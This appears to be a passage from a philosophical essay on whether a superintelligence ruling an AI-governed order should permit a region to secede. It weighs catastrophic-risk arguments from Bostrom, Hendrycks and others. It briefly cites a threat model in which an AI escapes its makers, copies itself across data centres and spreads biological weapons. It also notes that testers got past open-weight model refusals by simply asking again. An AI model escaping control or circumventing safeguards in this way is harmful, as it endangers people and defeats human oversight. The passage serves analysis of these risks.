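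Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, partly explain why Walter and Forsberg disagree. They follow 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013, excluding states with only two groups because these have no third group to be inspired by a concession. They test whether a group is more likely to start a war over territory after seeing another group gain autonomy, assuming that the effect halves every three years. They count a conflict as a new war if it kills at least 25 people in battle in a year, after two years without fighting.

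Autonomy increased the risk when a government granted it after fighting. In the first year, the chance of a new war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points for each group that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. The effect was close to zero after ten years, and the chance did not rise for groups that already had autonomy or a share of power. The average state in the data excluded four groups from power. If none of the four had autonomy and each decided independently whether to fight, the chance of at least one more war would rise by roughly ten percentage points in that first year.

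Concessions to groups that had not fought showed no such effect. Bormann and Savun illustrate the difference with India. In the 1950s Nehru's government made concessions only to moderates who rejected violence, and the movements for language-based states that followed were largely peaceful. Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists in the late 1960s, and violent movements spread in the northeast. A rebel leader there said in 1989 that the government would negotiate only with groups that showed their force. Governments that granted autonomy after defeating a rebellion also faced more new wars.

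This helps explain why Walter and Forsberg disagree. Many of the groups in Walter's data were aggrieved, and such groups are the most likely to react. Forsberg averaged over all groups, and most of her period falls after the end of the Cold War, when Bormann and Savun find little sign that autonomy set off further wars. But this does not show that Walter is right about why governments refuse.

The evidence that peaceful concessions are safe is weaker than the contrast with India suggests. Bormann and Savun's estimate of the effect of peaceful concessions is very imprecise, and its difference from the effect of concessions after fighting passes only a lenient statistical test. They also study new wars, so a peaceful concession could still encourage many peaceful demands that their results wouldn't show. Most importantly for secession, the concessions in their data are autonomy and seats in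 government. A group that gains independence sets a more striking example, and there are far fewer such cases to learn from. Still, the studies support refusing to reward violence much more strongly than they support refusing to let any group leave.

### Would a superintelligence need to look tough?

Walter's theory, as Bormann and Savun summarize it, applies only if the government expects to face other groups later, those groups can see what it does, their situation is similar enough for the example to be relevant, and they are unsure how determined the government is. An AI-governed order could easily meet all of these conditions except the last. Nobody would doubt that the superintelligence could stop a departure, and it could remove any doubt about whether it would by publishing its rule and following it, without making an example of anyone.

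A human government fears the next challenger partly because it may be unable to resist, or to tell a serious threat from a minor one. A superintelligence that could judge each group correctly and refuse the dangerous ones would also have little reason to refuse a harmless region because a dangerous one might apply next. This is an inference from Walter's theory, and it holds only to the extent that the superintelligence's judgement is as good as the argument assumes.

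Even if each case is judged correctly, though, the decision in one can affect the others. James Fearon argues in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* that nobody can decide case by case whether to partition states, because each partition changes the incentives of people elsewhere. For example, if groups get their own state after a certain amount of bloodshed, they have a reason to cause that much. *A More Orderly Disunion* (2020), a response to a proposal for a legal right to secede, argues that more people become willing to exercise a right once the law recognizes it.

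A superintelligence might create Fearon's problem by accident if, as in Yudkowsky's scheme, it gave extra weight to strong wishes. If it treated riots as evidence of how strongly a region wanted to leave, people would have a reason to riot, even though they could never win a fight. It would do better to measure this in a way that unrest could not affect, and to say so publicly. Bormann and Savun's results also suggest agreeing to peaceful requests early.

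Any public rule will also change which groups apply and how they prepare. A rule against leaving with a dangerous laboratory would lead some groups to close theirs, which is presumably the rule's purpose, and others to hide them. Requiring a two-thirds vote would encourage organizers to draw the region's boundary around their supporters. And if the first region to leave did well, others that had never considered leaving might apply. It would be strange to count that chain of departures against the first region, since the others would be acting on better information about what independence is like.

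A chain of departures becomes a problem when no single departure does harm but many together do. The remainder might manage without any one region and still fail without two hundred of them, and the chance of a catastrophe may grow with every additional independent group. A superintelligence could limit departures to, say, 100. But then a region that thought it might want to leave in thirty years would have a reason to apply now, before the places ran out, so the limit would cause the rush it was meant to prevent. It would also be unfair to the 101st region, whose people could have the same reasons for leaving as the first and pose no more danger, but would be refused because others had already left.

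## How dangerous could a group become once it had left?

A region of two million people could not defeat a superintelligence in a war, but it might still do terrible harm. Small countries can build nuclear weapons. Historians generally believe that Israel, with fewer than three million people, made its first around 1967 using a reactor France had helped build. A laboratory and a few skilled biologists might be enough to engineer a disease. How much a superintelligence should worry about this depends on what future technology makes possible, a question Bostrom tried to make more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

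### The vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and he thinks this is luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, the secret would eventually have leaked, and extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities.

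Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or something equally bad, such as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. Governments cannot watch and stop individuals reliably enough to make serious crimes almost impossible, and no institution can reliably make governments cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Many want money or power, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

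An AI-governed order would no longer be in this condition, since the superintelligence can enforce its decisions everywhere. A region that became fully independent would restore a small part of it. The paper does not discuss secession, so this extends its argument.

Two of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability could arise in a departed region. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization and whom no punishment can deter, will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage a single use can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably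 fall within a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. At one in a million, a region of two million people would have two.

A Type-2a vulnerability exists when powerful actors can devastate civilization and have ordinary incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whichever side struck first could destroy all the other's nuclear weapons, so each might attack out of fear of the other. He says a race to build superintelligence could create similar incentives, because the leading developer might launch an unsafe AI to avoid losing to someone more reckless. Even a region with a decent government could end up in such a race with another region after both had left.

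Judging a region's leaders would therefore tell a superintelligence only part of what it needs to know about the region's danger. Their good character would make a Type-2a disaster less likely, but it would do little to stop two unknown residents from causing a Type-1 disaster. Finding one of the two would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one destroyer or thousands, so the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of destroyers is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a three-order range and 5% of a six-order range.

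He also considers a government that refuses to monitor its citizens closely, perhaps because it values freedom or privacy too highly, even though any one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions. He calls such a state "delinquent", even if its institutions otherwise work admirably, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The imagined region could easily become such a state. But he objects to the refusal of safeguards, and a state can accept them and still be independent in most other ways. The hypothesis gives a reason to have the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. He says this power need not extend to making states cooperate on other matters.

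Bostrom does not conclude that the world should adopt mass surveillance or a global government. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but other reasons could outweigh it, and its strength depends roughly on how probable the hypothesis is. He lists ways both could go badly, including despotism, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Anyone who cites him to show that a superintelligence should refuse to allow the region has to make that judgement themselves.

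### Is mass destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. Many people in technology claim that guns, germs and computers let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson has yet to see data showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

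This is a good reason not to assume that lone individuals are growing more dangerous. It is less reassuring about a region that has left with power plants, a laboratory and two million people, because it could recruit a support team from among them. Past damage is also a poor guide to the risk of "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, because the data would look normal until somebody invented one.

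Hanson's broader objection does not depend on the data. He worries that extreme scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. An unlikely disaster that calls for more control is very hard to weigh against an equally unlikely one that calls for less. For example, a region that left might start a plague, but a superintelligence that nobody could leave might itself go wrong. He thinks anyone who looks for unappreciated benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for its unappreciated dangers.

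Control could create the people it is supposed to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could, is not a fixed group and that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant part of it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is so embittered by the Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are, though scholars of totalitarianism have described similar attitudes. Bostrom argues that halving the residual would reduce the risk only modestly, and if he is right, doubling it would increase the risk only modestly. Still, a superintelligence that kept a region by force should expect to make some enemies there.

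So far, the few groups that wanted to kill on a huge scale have mostly lacked the skill to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. In 1995, its best-known attack, using the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing AI as a matter of national security, argues that AI could have given such a group the expertise it lacked, from designing a pathogen to finding the materials.

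### How fast capability spreads

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that AI systems outperformed experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment had failed. A beginner who consults one of these systems may still fail when doing the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a hands-on test of whether AI helps novices complete tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, or with the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference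 that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the separate tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

The trial is evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary person into a capable virologist. But those models are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer ones. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit, because so few people in either group finished. And it has little bearing on the region, whose laboratory already employs trained biologists. The danger there depends mainly on whether AI helps experts do something that no expert could do before.

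There is also evidence that the capabilities of the best AI become available to everyone within months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and controls who uses it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. However, *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the true lag could be seven or eight months.

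AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A newer estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, from October 2026, is six to seven months. AISI warns that its result cannot be applied to other capabilities, so it does not show how fast skill in biology spreads. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. The safeguards on open-weight models hardly hindered AISI's tests. One model occasionally refused a task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times. Once developers release such a model, they cannot monitor how people use it or take it back.

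These lags measure how fast capability spreads when nobody effectively prevents it, in a market where some companies choose to publish their models. A superintelligence would not need to publish itself, and it could probably slow the spread of other powerful AI a great deal.

A group that is behind can still be dangerous. A region that stays four months behind the leader will still reach every level of capability the leader does, four months later. If one of those levels is enough to design a terrible disease, the lead gives the superintelligence four months to prepare for it. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

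### How the risk adds up

A risk of catastrophe that looks tolerable with one departed group can become a near certainty with a hundred. Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. The chance that one group causes a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With *n* groups, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − 0.999^(100*n*), which is 63% for ten groups and more than 99.9% for a hundred.

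The 0.1% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If each of a hundred groups ran that risk every year, the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe within a century would still be about 3%.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that the risks are independent and that nobody improves the defences. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century under different assumptions.

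| Assumption | 1 group | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 0.1% a year for each group | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The same, but defences stop 90% of catastrophes | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| The same, but defences stop 99.9% of catastrophes | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| A 10% chance that a dangerous technology exists; if it does, 1% a year for each group | 6.3% | 10% | 10% |

Defences that stop nine catastrophes in ten cancel out a tenfold increase in the number of groups. The defences would have to stop 999 in every 1,000 to keep the risk for the century at about 1% if a hundred groups left. But if everyone relies on the same defence, a flaw in it exposes everyone. If there were a 5% chance that this defence was worthless against some new weapon, the risk from a hundred groups would rise from 1% to about 6%.

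The last row describes a risk that the groups share. Each group still has an average risk of 0.1% a year, but the danger now depends on whether a certain easy and devastating technology is possible. If it is not, any number of groups can leave safely. If it is, even one group has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within the century, and ten groups are almost certain to cause one. Allowing only ten departures instead of a hundred would then achieve practically nothing. Finding out early whether the technology is possible would be far more useful. Bostrom's urn works this way, since a black ball is equally dangerous in the hands of anyone who can use it.

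Whether the superintelligence should count groups or people depends on the source of the danger. The danger from the apocalyptic residual depends on how many people live beyond the superintelligence's reach. A hundred independent towns of 20,000 would contain about as many potential destroyers as one region of two million, so limiting the number of groups that leave would be a poor safeguard. But the number of groups matters a great deal if the danger comes from governments that race or threaten one another, because the number of possible pairs of rivals grows much faster than the number of groups.

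Even well-meaning groups add to the risk. Bostrom points out that when actors can each take some step on their own, the chance that at least one takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. If a hundred groups each consider a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one runs it is about 63%.

The superintelligence should count only the risk that a departure adds. The two potential destroyers already lived in the region before it became independent. If the superintelligence would have stopped nine in ten such people and the region's own police would stop half, independence makes the danger from them five times as great. If the region's police were nearly as good as the superintelligence, perhaps because it had helped train and equip them, leaving would add very little danger.

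### Could a superintelligence defend everyone and forbid nothing?

A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else might not need to restrict the region. It could develop vaccines before anyone else could create the diseases, and fix the security flaws in every computer before anyone attacked it. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost, so good enough defences would make a black ball harmless. He also notes that even a month's delay can matter if a dangerous technology adds to the risk every month until defences are ready, and a superintelligence with a lead of decades would gain far more time than a month.

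But he allows that destruction might keep its advantage even at "technological maturity", when civilization can do nearly everything that is physically feasible. In that case a lead could not solve the problem permanently, because the region would eventually be able to make the weapon and the superintelligence would still have no adequate defence against it. So whether the superintelligence can safely be permissive depends on the balance of offence and defence, meaning whether attacking with a given technology is easier than protecting against it.

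Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a large advantage both in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. A single flaw that the defender misses is enough for an attacker. The computers that run infrastructure often go years without repairs, because they cannot be shut down for updates or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Hendrycks and colleagues consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient. More recent evidence suggests that frequent updates are not enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users.

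A superintelligence could probably remove much of the attacker's advantage in computing. Attackers exploit the delay in fixing flaws, which exists mostly because human work is slow and expensive. A superintelligence could find the flaws before attackers did, and repair old software even if the company that made it had gone out of business.

The delays in fighting a disease are partly physical. Suppose a germ first infects ten people, and the number of infected people then doubles every three days. It would infect about 10,000 people after 30 days, about 10 million after 60 days, and, if nothing slowed it, everyone on Earth after 90 days. A superintelligence might design a vaccine in an hour, but factories would still have to make billions of doses, and people's bodies would need time to respond. If that took three months, the vaccine would come too late. Detecting the germ early would matter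 more than intelligence, and so would defences already in place, such as filtered air in every building. Such defences don't restrict what anyone may do, but they would have to be installed in the region too, or its people would be unprotected.

Experts have sometimes judged it safer to prevent a threat than to rely on defending against it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which might evade immune defences. Leading researchers have called for a halt to work on them, although they would be very difficult to make. A superintelligence might eventually find a good defence, but until then, letting a region experiment with them would be reckless.

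A rival AI is a different kind of threat, because the superintelligence would be fighting something like itself, and their relative size would matter. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the computing power that goes into an AI has a correlation of more than 95% with its performance on standard tests. The region has one modest data centre, while the superintelligence could draw on nearly all the world's computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that whoever first builds a superintelligence might keep the advantage for years or indefinitely, and in an AI-governed order the superintelligence already has that advantage.

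The region could try to catch up by having AI improve AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. But the superintelligence could do the same with far more computers, so the region would probably fall further behind. The region could catch up only if it discovered a much more efficient method that the superintelligence had missed. That seems unlikely, although the hardware needed for a given level of AI ability does fall quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from no more than a year earlier.

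The more serious worry is that an AI could be dangerous without matching the superintelligence. A large lead would protect the superintelligence from being overthrown, but a much weaker AI might still be able to design a disease that could kill people everywhere, and the attacker would then have the advantage again. The region's government need not intend any of this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that escapes its makers' control, copies itself to other data centres, takes over robots and uses them to spread biological weapons.

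### Withholding the most dangerous capabilities

If defence cannot handle every threat, the superintelligence could deny the region certain capabilities and allow the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and limit its spread if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attack but the harm would stay local, they consider the answer debatable. Under this rule, the region's power plants and most uses of its data centre would be acceptable, but tools for making a contagious disease more deadly would be forbidden.

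They argue for non-proliferation because deterrence has limits. Great powers can restrain one another with threats, but "rogue actors", their term for terrorists and small pariah states, are less predictable, so others should limit what these groups can do. They would control advanced AI chips much as governments control enriched uranium, protect the most powerful models from theft, and build safeguards into the models people can use.

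The imagined region can be dangerous even though neither it nor its leaders are rogue actors. Once a capability is common there, even if only two residents would misuse it, they may get hold of it too. This is a reason to restrict the region that doesn't imply distrust of its government, and it would apply equally to people who stayed.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, though, is written for a world of rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent any state from gaining a "strategic monopoly", partly because AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The superintelligence in this case has such a monopoly, so the paper should not be read as a defence of an AI-governed order. Someone can accept its argument for keeping dangerous tools from small groups and still share its fear of a power that nobody can resist.

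Withholding only the dangerous capabilities also requires knowing which ones they are. Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on this too easily by treating invention as a blind draw. He proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another so that people can see which lines of research lead to disaster. He admits that critics may find the problem too complex, but replies that people have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them. The idea is more promising with a superintelligence, which could presumably draw such a map far better than any human institution.

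The superintelligence might not be able to tell a region that had left which experiments were dangerous. Bostrom describes the dilemma the physicist Leo Szilard would have faced if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, and the explanation would have spread the idea. A would-be killer could likewise learn where to look from a list of forbidden experiments. If the superintelligence kept the list vague, it would have to forbid a good deal of harmless research too, and the region's scientists would have to take its word that the restrictions were necessary.

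A less secretive approach would control equipment instead of ideas. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. The region could then keep its laboratory and go on producing vaccines, but it would depend on outside suppliers for DNA, and the superintelligence could cut off the supply.

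## Does a risk of catastrophe cancel the right to leave, and when does it justify force?

Suppose the superintelligence has withheld every capability it reasonably can, and a real chance remains that the region would cause a catastrophe after leaving. On Wellman's theory, the region's vote and its ability to govern itself gave it a right to leave. The danger might outweigh that right, or it might mean that the region never had one. If the region leaves anyway, the superintelligence needs a reason to use force against it, and the region's lack of a right to leave may not be one.

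### Croatia and the duty to stand aside

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Norway's low-risk departure from Sweden with Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia. Croatia declared independence without committing to protect its national minorities. Serbs in Croatia remembered that Croats had massacred Serbs during the Second World War, and Serbian leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia easily mobilized them for war. Few people who knew that history could have expected a peaceful separation.

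According to the encyclopedia, each of the main theories suits only one of these cases. It would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove that Sweden had treated them unjustly, as a remedial theory requires. But where war is likely, Wellman's conditions are too easy to meet, and secession should be a last resort against extreme violence or other gross abuses. A greater risk requires a worse injustice to justify secession. If a secession were likely to start a nuclear holocaust, even extreme injustice might not justify it.

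The encyclopedia also argues that a high risk removes the right altogether:

1. A group has a claim-right to secede only if others have a duty not to interfere.
2. If a secession is likely to cause massive violence, and the group is not itself suffering violence or serious injustice, others have no such duty. They may even be obliged to interfere.
3. The group therefore has no right to secede.

In other words, the risk undercuts the right. A defender of Wellman can reply that the right still exists and the risk only overrides it. Similarly, someone who misses lunch with a friend to save a drowning child has acted well but still owes the friend an explanation, because the rescue did not cancel the promise to meet.

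This reply points to a gap in step 2. The risk may show that others are free to interfere, all things considered, but they could still have had a pro tanto duty not to interfere that was outweighed. If that were impossible, no right could ever be overridden, because any right that gave way would never have existed. The encyclopedia later allows for this reply and leaves open which description is better.

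Its second argument is harder to answer. Wellman says that a group has no right to secede if the new state or the remaining one could not function, but that a danger to outsiders merely overrides the right. The encyclopedia calls this distinction arbitrary, since a regional war is at least as serious as a state that cannot provide basic justice. Wellman might answer that a group has a claim to territory only if it can do a state's job, and a group whose departure alarms its neighbours may do that job very well.

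That answer helps Croatia more than it helps the imagined region, because much of the danger in Croatia came from how other people would react. A state's job surely includes preventing its residents from killing foreigners, so if the region can't stop two of its own residents from releasing a plague, the region itself has failed. So even on Wellman's theory, a region that ran its laboratory badly would seem to lose the right altogether.

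It also matters who creates the danger. If any high risk of violence undercut the right to leave, a government could cancel a minority's right by threatening a massacre. The encyclopedia makes an exception for groups that are already suffering violence, but a believable threat might keep people from leaving before any violence began. A superintelligence should not count a war it would start itself as a risk of letting the region go.

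Weltman (2018) argues in *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession* that a group has a right to secede if and only if this would make the world better from a cosmopolitan point of view, roughly one that favours no particular state or people. On this theory, a catastrophic risk cannot override the right, because the risk already counts in deciding whether the right exists. That would suit a superintelligence that acts on everyone's idealized values. But it would give the region very little protection, since the right would only require the superintelligence to allow what it had already judged to be best.

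### What the region would be owed

If the risk overrides the region's right to leave, the superintelligence owes the region something for refusing. It should acknowledge the loss, and perhaps apologize and compensate the residents. It should look for a milder measure than refusal that would make the risk acceptable, such as moving one dangerous collection of germs out of the laboratory. Once the danger has passed, it should let the region go without making the residents prove their case again.

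If the risk undercuts the right, none of this follows automatically. The region would still acquire the right if the danger passed, because the reason for denying it would be gone, but the superintelligence would have no duty to help end the danger. Suppose five years of work on vaccines would make the region's departure safe. The superintelligence has a reason to start that work now if the right is overridden, but can wait until someone happens to do it if the right is undercut.

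Whether the risk undercuts the region's right to leave or overrides it probably depends on why the region is dangerous. If its government is careless with the laboratory, the risk undercuts the right. If it governs as well as any human government could, but the technology is too dangerous for any human government to control, it seems better to say that the risk overrides the right. The residents would then lose, through no fault of their own, something they had a claim to.

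In risky cases, the encyclopedia recommends self-government inside the existing state as a fair compromise between a group's wish to rule itself and other people's safety. The region might run its own schools, courts and taxes while the superintelligence kept control of the laboratory. This offer makes sense whether the risk overrides the right to leave or cancels it, but the region could demand self-government, rather than just request it, only if its right were overridden and not cancelled.

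### When the institution is a superintelligence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan's latest work holds that a group's right to secede depends on whether existing institutions can adequately reduce the risks that its secession would pose to morally important interests. A group could therefore have the right to secede in one century and not in another. If an outside power could have guaranteed the safety of Croatia's Serbs and kept every army behind its border, Croatia's secession might have been about as safe as Norway's.

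A superintelligence could be that power. It could protect minorities, stop invasions and prepare defences against many kinds of weapon. If Buchanan is right, more groups should have a right to leave an AI-governed order than to leave a state today, including groups with no grievance. A superintelligence could prevent secession more easily than any other power, but it would also remove most of the reasons for preventing it. Buchanan did not write about AI, so this argument extends his view.

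The main exception is a danger that spreads faster than any defence, such as the germ that could infect everyone within three months. Against such a danger, the superintelligence would be in much the same position as a human government, and the region's right to leave would be in doubt for the same reason.

Buchanan's test also has to change when the institution that could reduce the risk is the one the group wants to leave. Suppose filtering the air in every public building would make the region's laboratory acceptably safe for everyone else, but the superintelligence never installs the filters. Under Buchanan's test, the region has no right to leave because the risk stays high, so the superintelligence gains from its own neglect. A fairer test would depend on which risks the superintelligence could reduce at a reasonable cost, whether or not it has done so.

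A right of this kind could also disappear. If leaving is safe only because the superintelligence monitors for outbreaks, the region has no right to a form of independence that ends that monitoring.

### A missing right is not a reason for war

Suppose the region has no right to leave but declares independence anyway, opens its own courts and stops obeying the superintelligence, all without hurting anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a state may still be wrong to use force against such a group. On the dominant view in just war theory, the study of when and how people may fight, force must remedy a very serious injustice or protect a very important right, and it must be proportionate to what is at stake. The same limits apply to separatists, who may have a right to their own state without being justified in fighting for it.

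The encyclopedia says that philosophers of secession have not worked out when a state may use force against people who have no right to secede. But it separates the right to reject a state's authority from the right to be recognized as a new state, with the access to trade and loans that recognition brings. This suggests that a superintelligence could, without using force, decline to recognize the region, refuse to supply it with advanced chips, and keep protecting the 600,000 residents who wanted to stay.

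The danger itself would have to justify any force. If the region lacked a right to leave only because its government was too weak to run the schools, sending in armed machines would be absurd. But if its laboratory were leaking a deadly germ, the superintelligence could act against the laboratory whether or not the region had a right to leave.

Superior intelligence would not relax these limits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considers whether humans might have an intermediate moral status, so that it would be permissible to sacrifice them for far higher beings but not for one another. He leaves the question open. Even if humans did have that status, a superintelligence that attacked the region to protect other humans would be sacrificing some humans for others, which would still be forbidden.

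### Forbidding a risk and paying for it

In his main argument, Nozick imagines people who hire private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates the territory. A few "independents" refuse to join and enforce their own rights, which leaves gaps in the agency's territory. A region that left an AI-governed order would be one such gap. Nozick asks when the agency may forbid an independent to do something that risks harming its clients but may harm nobody.

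Nozick admits that no theory of natural rights has found a principled way to decide which risks to forbid. One option is to forbid any action whose expected harm, the chance of harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a fixed limit. But the natural rights tradition he starts from holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the limit would have to be about a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 worth of damage has an expected cost of one cent, so a limit that low would forbid nearly everything people do.

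An alternative is to permit risky acts if the person responsible compensates the victims afterwards or pays everyone who bears the risk in advance. Neither would work well for a global catastrophe. There might be nobody left to pay the victims afterwards. Nobody knows the right price for an advance payment, and paying one dollar to each of the world's eight billion people would cost every resident of the region $4,000.

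That leaves prohibition, but Nozick thinks the people who benefit from a prohibition may have to compensate those it restricts. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, they should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, because, unlike driving, it is not something almost everyone does as a normal part of life.

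Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid something only if they compensate those they stop. This is his reply to those who would object that people with a right to forbid something owe nothing for doing so, and that people without that right should not forbid it at all. So even if the danger undercuts the region's right to leave, the superintelligence could still owe the region compensation.

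How much it would owe is unclear, because Nozick measures disadvantage against the normal situation. If fifty other regions had already left with their own laboratories, a region that had to give up its laboratory would be disadvantaged in the same way as the epileptic. The first region to leave might be owed the least, because nobody else would be running an independent laboratory and it might have lost nothing that others had.

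A region could not make money by inventing a danger. Nozick says that a person who plans something only so that others will pay him to drop it deserves nothing for dropping it, and he compares this to blackmail. The superintelligence could therefore forbid a frightening experiment without compensating the region, if the region had designed it only to be paid for not running it. The region could still claim compensation for having to give up useful medical research.

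Nozick also expects the cost of compensation to discourage unnecessary prohibitions. People will not want to pay for a restriction if the security they gain is worth less than the loss to those it restricts. This check would probably fail in an AI-governed order. A superintelligence with the whole world's resources could pay the region generously for giving up almost anything, so its willingness to pay would not show that the restriction was worth having.

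### The means, the plan and the weapon

Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, and preventive force against a threat that may arise later. The United Nations Charter permits a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". McMahan points out in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that insisting on waiting for the attack may once have seemed reasonable, because war was usually disastrous for everyone and a state that waited could often still defend itself.

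Michael Walzer allows a state to strike somewhat earlier. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he sets three conditions: the enemy clearly intends to do harm, its preparations have turned that intention into a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel met them in 1967, when it attacked Egypt first. He did not think a country's growing strength alone justified attacking it.

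David Luban defends a limited kind of preventive war in *Preventive War* (2004). He bases the usual ban on striking first on its value in preventing wars, whereas Walzer bases it on rights. Luban argues that a general permission for preventive war would make wars too frequent and routine, so he would allow it only against serious threats from "rogue states". By these he means, roughly, militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to do harm. Shue (2005) reads this as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy of "preemption", which he and Luban agree was really prevention.

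Suppose first that the region has a laboratory, a data centre and trained biologists, which give it the means to do harm, but its government intends nothing dangerous. Walzer would find neither the intention nor the preparation, and Luban would not find a rogue state. Nozick would also rule out force. He argues that if an act could lead to harm only through the same person's later decision to do wrong, nobody may forbid it unless it is a planned step towards that wrong. He applies this even when waiting makes it harder for others to respond.

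Nozick argues that whether a risk justifies force depends on whether the harm still requires a further decision, not on how probable the harm is. If a country were spinning a roulette wheel that had a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of war on its neighbour, the neighbour could act in self-defence, because the country would already have done everything that the harm requires. The neighbour could not attack a country that was merely arming, even if the chance of an eventual war were just as high, because that country would still have to decide to attack.

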